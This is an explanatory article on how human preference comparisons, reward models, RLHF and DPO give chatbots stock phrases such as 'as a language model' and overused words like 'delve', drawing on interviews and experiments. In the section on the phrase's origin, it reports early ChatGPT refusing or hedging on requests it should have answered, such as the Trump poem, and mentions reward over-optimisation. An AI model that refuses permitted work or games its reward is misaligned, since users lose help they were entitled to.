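# How human choices between chatbot answers produce a model's stock phrases

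## How a chatbot is trained on choices between answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its developer has trained it further so that it answers people instead of continuing what they wrote. For part of this training, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and adjust the model until it writes more of what people pick. The resulting chatbots are far more useful than their predecessors, but they also have stock phrases, wordings that a model uses far more often than the content of its answers requires. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, the company listed one such phrase among the model's faults, its frequent restatement that it is a language model.

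### From continuing text to answering

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of writing. The model holds a great deal of information but is awkward to talk to. Given the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?", it may answer, or it may equally produce four more questions like those on a recipe forum, since both are plausible continuations of the text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next piece of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

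"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight changes in how it collected the data, so the paper covers much that the company's short announcement of ChatGPT leaves out.

The first remedy is demonstration training, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI gave them model-written suggestions to help them compose their replies, so some of the phrasing in the demonstrations may have come from a model, though OpenAI does not say how much. The company mixed these conversations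 with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue.

After this stage the model answers questions. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, says that demonstrations teach form and preference training teaches taste. The usual reason for not teaching taste by demonstration as well is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on these methods, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Most people could give some answer, including people who could not write a good goldfish poem themselves.

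### What the rater sees and what the record keeps

To collect comparisons for ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, selected one of the model's messages at random, and had the model generate several alternatives to it. Trainers then ranked the alternatives from best to worst. In the InstructGPT project, the people judging the answers, called raters, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference comparisons, which are pairs of answers with one judged better than the other. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in that training set yielded a much larger number of comparisons.

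Here are two invented answers to the earlier rice question. Answer A reads, "Cooked rice freezes well if you cool it quickly, and it keeps for about a month." Answer B reads, "It is important to note that cooked rice freezes well if you cool it quickly, and it keeps for about a month." Both give the same advice, but B starts with six extra words that add nothing a cook could use.

The appendices to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* show the screens on which a rater would have judged such a pair. On the first screen, the rater gives each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. On the second, the rater ranks the answers. OpenAI encouraged ties where two answers seemed about equally good. In its guidance for the final evaluations,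 OpenAI asked for clear language and warned against long or rambling answers. For borderline cases, it told raters to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The criteria quoted in the paper don't include favouring any particular phrase.

A and B would get the same yes-or-no answers, and probably the same score out of seven. A careful rater might well declare a tie, but suppose this rater puts B first. The training record then contains only a prompt *x*, a winning answer *y_w* and a losing answer *y_l*, in the notation of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

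The record does not show why the rater chose B. The opening may have made B sound more careful, B may have looked more thorough because it was longer, or the rater may have been on the two-hundredth pair of the day and clicked whichever answer was on the left. Only the first reason concerns the phrase itself, but all three leave the same record. The scores and yes-or-no labels do not help, because none of them concerns wording and the training calculation for the InstructGPT reward model uses only the order of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that raters could instead edit an answer to improve it or write a critique, either of which would have shown whether the six words mattered.

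A pairwise comparison may also hide how strong a preference is, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some projects do ask for this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, used an eight-point scale in its early work, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that developers still reduced these grades to a binary signal before training on them. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be right or all may be wrong.

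Pairs as close as A and B do occur. Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT showed him two completions side by side, with very similar content, for him to choose between. Even on ordinary material, OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A single record is therefore weak evidence, and the method depends on a great many records.

### From records to scores

Training needs a score for any answer the model might write, including answers no rater has seen. Developers get it from a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

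The bridge from choices to numbers is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap between two scores, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Each further point adds less, because the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

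The developer fits the reward model by running this in reverse. The winners are known, and the task is to find scores that would have made those wins likely. For each recorded pair the training procedure computes a penalty,

loss = −log σ(*s*(winner) − *s*(loser)),

and adjusts the reward model to shrink it. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the penalty is about 0.69. If it puts the winner two points ahead, the penalty falls to about 0.13, and if it puts the loser two points ahead, the penalty rises to about 2.1. Each adjustment pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, hardest where the reward model had the order most wrong. Only the gap counts. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

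Suppose many raters compare pairs like the rice answers and pick the version with the extra opening 55 times in 100. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2 points in favour of the opening. The formula has no term for why the raters preferred it. Lambert's list of what goes into a reward model's single score includes helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used. A real reward model is also a network that must generalise from the pairs it was trained on, so it can misjudge wording in ways no rater intended.

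### Training the chatbot on the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot now practises against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts for this step, with no human labels attached. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

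average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

The reference model is the model that preference training starts from, usually the one trained on demonstrations. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL coefficient, β, sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the chatbot could drift to kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

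For ChatGPT, OpenAI repeated the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing with PPO several times. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of commercial systems rarely stop after one pass and keep updating the preference data and reward models. Raters in a later round may therefore be choosing among answers that earlier rounds have shaped.

A common alternative does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that the chatbot's own probabilities can play the part of the scores. In their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, the score of an answer is

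*s*(answer) = β × log(probability under the chatbot / probability under the reference model).

An answer scores well to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was at the start. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry penalty gives a loss that the developer can minimise on the recorded pairs, without having the chatbot write new answers during training. On the rice pair, DPO raises the probability of B relative to A. Since the two answers differ only in their openings, the adjustment mostly affects the probability of the opening.

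### What has changed by 2026

Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it pays workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. It also says the training aims for a model whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution, which is a different target from the answers raters pick.

Developers now use other kinds of judgement alongside human ones. An AI model can compare the answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that receives Claude's constitution, a prompt and several candidate answers. The judge explains in two or three sentences which answer is best by the constitution's principles, then ends with a line containing only that answer's number. Developers can also break quality down into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not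 met, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count readability among the advantages of rubrics, because a single score from a reward model makes it hard to understand why an answer did well or badly. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly, and Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call training on such checks the method of choice for eliciting reasoning.

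A program that checks only a final number gives the same reward whether or not the solution opens with "It is important to note that". Most of what people ask a chatbot has no final number to check. For these requests, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. AI judges read prose much as human raters do, and may have biases of their own. Lambert writes that no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

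Training still relies on comparisons, whoever makes them, and each comparison still records very little. In the rice example, the user wanted to know about the freezer, the guidance to raters didn't mention openings, and the rater may not have noticed the six words. How can a choice between two answers establish a wording that nobody asked for?

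## Where "as a language model" came from

In 2022, OpenAI complained about a formula ChatGPT used to begin sentences, with variants such as "As a language model trained by OpenAI" and "As an AI language model". The chatbot often went on to decline the request or hedge its answer. The formula's history is unusually easy to trace for a stock phrase, because OpenAI offered an explanation for it at the launch and two people who worked on ChatGPT later discussed it in an interview.

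### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI listed the phrase and wordiness as a single limitation and gave two causes. One was bias in the training data, since the company said trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive. The other was over-optimisation, which means training a model to raise its score from the reward model past the point where higher scores go with better answers.

The only trainer preference OpenAI named was for longer answers. It didn't say that trainers liked hearing about language models. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, later suggested a reason for the preference for length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*: developers tend to train on one message at a time, and a short reply that invites a follow-up looks less complete than one that covers every possibility.

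A preference for longer answers directly explains the wordiness, but only partly explains the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", since any other seven words would lengthen an answer just as much. Over-optimisation can exaggerate a bias towards this wording in the reward model's scores, but something else must have caused that bias first. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists the phrase alongside "Certainly!" among the recurring signs of over-optimised early chat models. Which training errors produce such signs is still an open question, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model may fit the preferences badly or fit its training pairs too closely, or the fault may lie in how the developer optimises the chatbot.

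### How the words could have got in

Perhaps the trainers' example answers contained the formula, or OpenAI told trainers to use it. Raters may have chosen answers with the formula because it sounded candid, safe or thorough. They may also have chosen answers for something else, such as length or a proper refusal, and those answers also contained the formula.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it has ever been to Portugal. It could answer "Yes, I loved Lisbon," "No, I'm a computer program and I've never travelled," or "As a language model trained by OpenAI, I have never travelled." If the model learned the phrase from example answers, the third answer should already be common straight after demonstration training, before raters compare any answers. If raters liked the wording itself, they should prefer the third answer to the second, which is just as honest. If they only wanted honesty,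 they should prefer both to the Lisbon answer and choose about equally between them. If they liked the extra length, seven words of any other harmless padding should do as well as the phrase.

OpenAI could check this with the rankings it collected and copies of the model saved between training stages. It has published neither, so the evidence consists of guidance to trainers, recollections and a few outputs.

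### What OpenAI told its trainers

Some users thought engineers had typed in the disclaimers. Albergotti's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (2023) quotes the commentator Alexander Zubatov as saying they seemed "hard coded". OpenAI rejected this explanation two weeks later in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), writing that its models learn their behaviour from data and that nobody programs it explicitly. It also released the part of its guidelines for raters, whom it called reviewers, that covers political and controversial topics.

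The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the lists of dos and don'ts. On a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe some viewpoints and should not side with a party. If a user asks for an argument for something, it should generally write one unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous. For example, OpenAI said it should provide an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers". None of these rules requires the phrase "as a language model". The refusal that Kopytoff (2023) reports for pornography requests doesn't include it either, since it consists only of the article's title, *‘I can’t answer that’*.

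The day after OpenAI released the guidelines, which asked for no qualifiers in answers to the fossil-fuel request, a blogger tried that request on ChatGPT. According to Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave, Who Gets to Decide*, ChatGPT began "As an AI language model" and added that taking a position on such an issue was not within its programming. It then offered some arguments and closed with a paragraph on the harms of fossil fuels, introduced by "it is important to note".

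That is only one output, so it is weak evidence against the idea that written instructions put the phrase there. The guidelines are also dated July 2022, but Kopytoff reports that OpenAI updated them in December, after the launch. Critics had been citing ChatGPT's refusal to argue for fossil fuels, so OpenAI may have added the example in response, and the version that Boucher used may not have learned from it. OpenAI also quotes guidance for reviewers to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", which ChatGPT's opening sentence nearly paraphrases. Reviewers following that guidance could have taught the chatbot the message without anyone prescribing the words.

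The labelling instructions for InstructGPT don't settle where the phrase came from either, since the published criteria don't cover how a model should describe itself. The closest rule is one against misleading the user, which a conscientious rater might apply to a chatbot that claims to have enjoyed visiting Lisbon. While collecting the training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and said it was still exploring refusals. Raters following those priorities had little reason to reward a disclaimer for its own sake.

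A similar phrase appears in the InstructGPT material. One of the sample prompts that OpenAI wrote to illustrate what users sent is a conversation in which an assistant introduces itself as "an AI created by OpenAI". Raters weren't judging this phrase, because it was part of the user's prompt, but it suggests that the text OpenAI collected already contained self-introductions of this kind.

OpenAI released only part of its reviewer guidelines, and it also held weekly meetings where reviewers could ask questions. If someone recommended the phrase in one of those meetings, there may be no written record of it.

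The words might also have come from a hidden prompt, text that the developer places ahead of the user's message. In *ChatGPT prompt speculations*, Card describes asking ChatGPT to repeat that text. The reply began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". A chatbot given that sentence would only need to change "you" to "I" to produce something close to the stock phrase. But the reply came from a later version, based on GPT-4, so we can't tell from it what the prompt contained in 2022. OpenAI may have written the later prompt using a description that the chatbot had already made familiar.

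### What the people who built it remember

The most direct testimony, from March 2023, is in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI" had emerged in training and "wasn't explicitly put in there", but that human raters had ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, agreed, saying "I think that's what happened." Agarwal explained that OpenAI had given raters a list of criteria such as truthfulness, and that the raters also began to prefer what they considered good practice, "like not pretending to be something that you're not".

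Schulman's account of the project fits this. The InstructGPT task, completing a text in a helpful way, had confused the people labelling the data. Schulman told Patel that with a chatbot they already had an intuitive idea of "what a helpful robot should be like" and needed less explanation. Raters relying on their own idea of a robot could easily have decided that a good one tells users what it is.

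Leike and Agarwal were speaking from memory and gave no figures, but they were in a position to know, and their accounts are the best evidence that raters' choices played a part. They are weaker evidence that raters liked the phrase itself. Agarwal's example of good practice is about honesty, and "I'm a computer program" would satisfy it just as well. A rater who saw the phrase next to an answer claiming to have loved Lisbon would choose the phrase because it was true, and the reward model could learn from that choice to favour honesty, the wording, or some mixture. Repetition would not have bothered raters much either, because someone judging a single message may see the phrase only once, while a user may see it in every other answer for an afternoon.

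Leike also said that OpenAI wanted a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI system, avoid claiming abilities it lacks, and refuse when asked for something it isn't supposed to do. So the idea behind the phrase came from OpenAI as well as the raters, even if nobody at the company dictated the wording.

Raters could also favor the phrase when it appeared in a refusal. Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences, and it learned to refuse often. Albergotti reported that OpenAI's researchers had noticed it refusing requests it should have answered. In the best-known case, ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities but wrote one about Joe Biden's. OpenAI had no rule or training designed to make it avoid Trump. Albergotti suggested that raters may have marked down incendiary answers and that the model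 then also avoided Trump because his name often appears near incendiary text.

That is a reporter's suggestion, but the mechanism is plausible. A rater who thinks they are rejecting abuse also rewards the wording of the polite refusal, which often included "as a language model". Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone for early chatbots' excessive refusals, because developers' guidelines for the data also set the balance between safety and usefulness.

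### How examples and choices combine

Raters can choose a phrase only if the model has already written it. The model underlying ChatGPT had learned from ordinary text, which rarely uses "as a language model" to describe the writer. Something else must have made the phrase common enough to appear in the answers that raters compared.

A few example answers might have been enough to teach the model to disclaim abilities. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email, or say they could call the user an Uber. He recalled that the team collected "something like 30" examples in which the model explained that it lacked the ability in question. Mixed in with the other data, these examples worked, and the model also disclaimed many abilities they had not covered. Thirty examples would be about one in 400 of the InstructGPT demonstrations alone.

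Schulman did not mention the phrase "as a language model". But an answer saying that a chatbot can't send an email has to explain why, and the obvious reason is that it is a language model. This is compatible with Leike's statement that nobody explicitly put the line in, because someone writing an example to stop false claims about email would be unlikely to think of it as adding a stock phrase. Trainers worked from model-written suggestions, which could then have spread the sentence to more demonstrations.

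Once the model occasionally writes the formula, comparisons can make it more common. Suppose, hypothetically, that after demonstration training it appears in 2% of the answers to some type of question. If raters rank four answers at a time, the chance that at least one contains the formula is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. With nine answers, it is about 17%. If those answers tend to win, for whatever reason, the next version of the model will use the formula more. If its rate reaches 10%, the formula will appear in about 34% of four-answer rankings and 61% of nine-answer rankings, giving raters more opportunities to reward it.

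The same arithmetic makes an established habit harder to remove. If 90% of answers contain the formula, about two-thirds of four-answer rankings will have it in all four. In those rankings, a rater who is sick of the formula can't mark it down, because no answer omits it.

### Do people prefer answers that sound less human?

Someone could test part of this with public data. Anthropic has released its early comparisons, made for training a helpful and harmless assistant, and a short program could count how often the formula occurs in the chosen and rejected answers. Nobody seems to have published such a count. A fair test would have to compare answers of similar length and separate refusals from the rest. The results would also describe Anthropic's raters and models, which may differ from OpenAI's.

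The nearest published study includes those comparisons but asks a broader question. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, investigated whether people prefer chatbot answers that sound like a person. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small language model from before the chatbot era, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said". The score is

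HumT(text) = log [ P("he/she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ].

A score above zero means the text is more typical of a person. "Hello!" scores above zero, and a string of computer code scores below. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of each text, which suits a study of openings. As a check, four annotators judged samples by hand, and the texts they considered human-like scored higher on average.

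Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preferences. In every collection, the preferred answers were less human-like on average than the rejected ones. The differences were small. The largest was about 4%, in PRISM, a collection from about 1,500 participants in 75 countries with many questions about values. (The averages were 0.04 for preferred answers and 0.08 for rejected ones. One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, apparently by mistake, since the next calculation requires them in this order.) For greetings, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants' age, gender, race and familiarity with chatbots made no detectable difference.

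Some of the pairs contain wording close to "as a language model". Asked "how old are you?", one chatbot claimed to be 30 and another wrote "I am an AI and do not have a physical form", and the user preferred the second answer. In another pair, the user asked for a server configuration file. The losing answer opened with a greeting and began to clarify what it could not do "as a responsible and honest assistant", while the winning answer went straight to the file. People may welcome a disclaimer that corrects a false impression and dislike one that delays a routine answer, though two examples can't establish that.

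Cheng and colleagues also used DPO to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 model on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was the less human-like one. They showed people the new and original models' answers to 500 prompts where the new answer was clearly less human-like. People preferred the new model's answer for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their comments are more informative. One annotator disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things", which is close to the attitude Agarwal attributed to OpenAI's raters. Others liked the new answers for being less wordy, so they would presumably dislike "as a language model", which adds words.

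In the same experiment's control condition, training on 500 preference pairs picked at random also made the model sound less human. Ordinary preference data evidently favor less human-sounding answers enough to change how a chatbot talks, even when nobody has selected the pairs for tone.

These findings make it more plausible that raters in 2022 rewarded a chatbot for sounding like a machine. They are only indirect evidence that raters liked the phrase "As a language model", because HumT does not isolate its effect. The pronoun "I" is among the features most strongly associated with a human-like score, so "As a language model, I cannot" combines a machine's self-description with a word typical of human-like text. Longer texts also tended to score as less human-like in at least part of the data, so the preference for less human-like answers may partly be the preference for longer answers that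 OpenAI had already identified. An answer can also sound impersonal without a disclaimer. "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" scores low on human-like tone, and someone who prefers it to "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" might still not want "As a language model" in front of it.

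## Experiments on whether people choose the words that models overuse

The direct way to find out whether raters like a phrase is to show them two texts that differ in little else. Nobody seems to have tried this with "as a language model". The nearest experiments test words that chatbots bring to scientific writing, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". These words make a cleaner test in one respect, because no developer had a policy of favouring them, whereas raters had a reason to reward a disclaimer like "as a language model" however it was worded.

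### Raters in India and the word "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first chose which words to test. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause, which excluded words like "omicron". They kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. "Delves" had risen from 0.2 to 14 uses per million words in published abstracts, and ChatGPT's own abstracts contained 183 per million. The words were far rarer in the preprints, news and Wikipedia articles that Juzek and Ward checked, so ordinary text doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses them so often.

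They also measured how predictable the human and ChatGPT abstracts were for Meta's Llama 2, before and after Meta tuned it into a chatbot. The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable for the untuned model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable for the tuned one. Something in the tuning had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but the measure covers whole abstracts, so it can't isolate the 21 words.

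Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each abstract, one from a prompt that asked for four of the 21 words and one from a prompt that banned all 21. Each participant saw 20 pairs and said which abstract in each was better. Five pairs tested the words, ten were distractors in which neither abstract contained them, and five were for practice or checked attention and command of English. After exclusions, the test pairs had 607 ratings, or about 20 each.

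Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, by a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). In half of the 30 test pairs, one version had "delve" in its opening sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, a result far from statistically significant.

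Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT and voted against it for that reason. They also later regretted forcing the overused words into the abstracts. One abstract, about blood pressure after spinal injury, ends with the claim that the findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending" the subject. Participants might reject that sentence even if they had no opinion about the word "surpass".

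### The same model before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025) began *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* by comparing a base model, Llama 3.2-3B Base, with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, the version that Meta trained to act as an assistant, partly with DPO. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to continue, and each model wrote more than two million words.

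"Nuanced" rose the most proportionally, from 0.6 uses per million words in the Base text to 51.4 in the Instruct text. "Firstly" went from 2.4 to 119.2 and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The exact ratios are unreliable because 0.6 per million in a sample this size means only one or two uses, compared with about 100 uses of "nuanced" in the Instruct text. The list also includes "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the Instruct text repeated the word where the Base text drifted off topic. Someone therefore still has to read the list before drawing conclusions from it.

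Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and all but one were also more common in Instruct's text than in the human-written second halves. The 814 words include 28 of the 32 that earlier researchers had named as typical of chatbots. The overuse therefore appears mostly after the base model is trained, which makes it hard to attribute to its web training text.

The cause could still be anything Meta did between Base and Instruct, including demonstration training, safety training and training to use software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to inflate particular words. Later evidence weakens this argument. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a published copy from each stage of training, by asking each copy 200 times to pick a word. The base model never chose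 "serendipity", which chatbots often pick. The word appeared after demonstration training, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. It was rare in the training data, so the model had not simply copied it from the examples.

Asking a model to pick a word is an unusual task, and two smaller models in the same study never picked "serendipity" at any stage. But in at least one case, a model began to favour a word after training on demonstrations, and training on comparisons then reduced that preference. Counting words before and after all the tuning can't distinguish this sequence from the one Juzek and Ward propose, so they needed to test people.

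### Thirty pairs of abstracts

This time they let the model choose its own words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, boiled 50 abstracts down to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward then scored every abstract by how many of the inflated words it contained:

score(text) = sum over all its words of (percentage increase from Base to Instruct) / 1000.

One "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, one "revolutionize" adds about 1.2, and one "of" adds 0.002. The researchers excluded any abstract containing one of the 21 words from 2024, because people had begun to recognise them, so the experiment did not test "delve". For each set of keywords, they compared the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest, and they kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points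 and 104 words. Matching the lengths prevents the preference for longer answers from affecting the result.

The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in African countries and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in such places. Each participant judged 20 of the pairs, along with a few checks. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, about 135 per pair. Of these ratings, 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

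Juzek and Ward report a chi-square test with p < 0.01 for the 52.4% figure, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But the test may overstate the evidence because it treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from 213 people looking at the same 30 pairs. If one abstract is better written than its partner, all 135 or so ratings of that pair will tend to favor it.

A second analysis, a mixed-effects regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives 52.4%. Its *z* value of 33.2 measures the distance from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, the share expected if participants had no preference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so the experiment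 suggests a preference for the words but doesn't establish one.

If the preference is real, it is small. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 points between the two scores. That is half the gap in the rice example, and it is the combined effect of several words. A small gap can still matter, because optimisation may enlarge it.

In the pairs containing "nuanced", participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the rest. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Because "nuanced" is worth so many points, these pairs had some of the widest gaps in score, so participants should have preferred the high-scoring version most strongly there. The experiment therefore explains the rise of "nuanced" less well than that of the other words, even though tuning increased its use the most.

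Juzek and Ward noticed this split only after collecting the data, and eight pairs aren't many. They suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants, as "delve" had. Perhaps Meta's raters liked the word before it became a cliché, and participants had since tired of it. The explanation could then still hold, but people who have spent years around chatbots would be poor stand-ins for the raters who trained the earlier ones. Demonstration training may equally have taught the model to overuse the word, whether or not raters liked it.

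The participants differed from company raters in other ways too. They judged scientific abstracts, whereas company raters see all kinds of answers. They also earned an average of $15 an hour and worked from a few lines of instruction. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they couldn't ethically reproduce the pay and pressure that many company raters work under.

### Nigerian English

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT's writing, and many Nigerians objected. One person quoted by TheCable, a Nigerian news site, called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". Others worried that teachers would accuse students of cheating for using words their schools had taught them. According to Pulse Nigeria, Graham answered that using needlessly complicated words isn't using a language better.

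As Willison (2024) summarises it, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern proposed that companies such as OpenAI send rating work to countries like Nigeria, where wages are low and English is excellent, and that the chatbots pick up the raters' formal English. If so, "delve" is an ordinary word that moved from one kind of English to another.

Juzek and Ward had already searched the International Corpus of English, which holds samples of English from many countries, and found that the 21 words were not especially common in any national variety. Most of the samples contain only about a million words, though, so a rare word may appear only a few times in any of them.

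Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used a natural experiment as a better test. In March 2024 the rating platform Remotasks, owned by Scale AI, cut off its workers in Nigeria. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023, before the cutoff, and released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after it. If Nigerian raters had shaped Llama 2, tuning should have moved that model towards Nigerian English but should not have done the same to Llama 3.1.

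Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred in the models' answers and in samples of Nigerian and American writing. The measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. Tuning moved both models further from both kinds of English. Llama 2 moved about 0.003 less far from the Nigerian sample than from the American one, and Llama 3.1 moved about 0.002 further from the Nigerian sample than from the American one. The directions of these differences fit the theory, but the differences are tiny.

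The counts for "delve" are smaller still. The word was about four times as frequent in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but it appeared only five times in the Nigerian sample. The tuned Llama 2 used it seven times and the tuned Llama 3.1 12 times, in similar amounts of text. If the theory were right, Llama 3.1 should have used it less, because it was trained after the Nigerian workers had gone. Chooi draws no conclusion from numbers this low. The claim that Meta used Remotasks workers at all is also an inference, though a reasonable one.

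Chooi's better evidence is that the tuned Llama 2 tended to write "it is" where the tuned Llama 3.1 wrote "it's", and formal Nigerian English also avoids contractions. But Meta may have changed much else between the two models, including the example answers.

The theory also has difficulty explaining overused words in other languages. Juzek's later paper, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news writing. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), it found that a verb meaning "emphasise" was overused in 24 of the 34 languages. Nigerian English can't explain that by itself, unless the model learned the habit in English and carried it into the other languages.

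### Age and haste

Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. Juzek and Ward therefore wonder whether young raters favour words that were already spreading, and chatbots have thus sped up an ordinary change between generations. Their own participants averaged about 30 years old. Showing the same pairs to 25- and 65-year-olds would test this, but they leave that to future research.

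They also suggest that raters skim. A rater with no background in biology, choosing between two dense paragraphs about bacterial signalling, may take "intricate" as a sign that the writer knows the subject. On this view, raters use the word as a quick sign of quality, whether or not they like it, and the model learns to use it more often.

Juzek and Ward dropped 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%, from their 2025 experiment. Of these, 158 had missed instructions in the middle of an abstract to click the left button, 18 had answered too quickly too often, and 11 had finished too few pairs. Dropping inattentive participants is standard practice, and other online studies have lost similar shares. But if skimming causes the preference, the excluded participants should show it most clearly, and the 52.4% comes only from the more careful participants who remained.

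The excluded participants' choices could help show whether they clicked at random or glanced at each abstract and judged it by its vocabulary. Random clicks would split about evenly between the two versions, while people judging by vocabulary would choose the version with the overused words more than 52.4% of the time. The participants who were kept may also have read quickly, since the minimum time for a pair of abstracts was only about 15 seconds.

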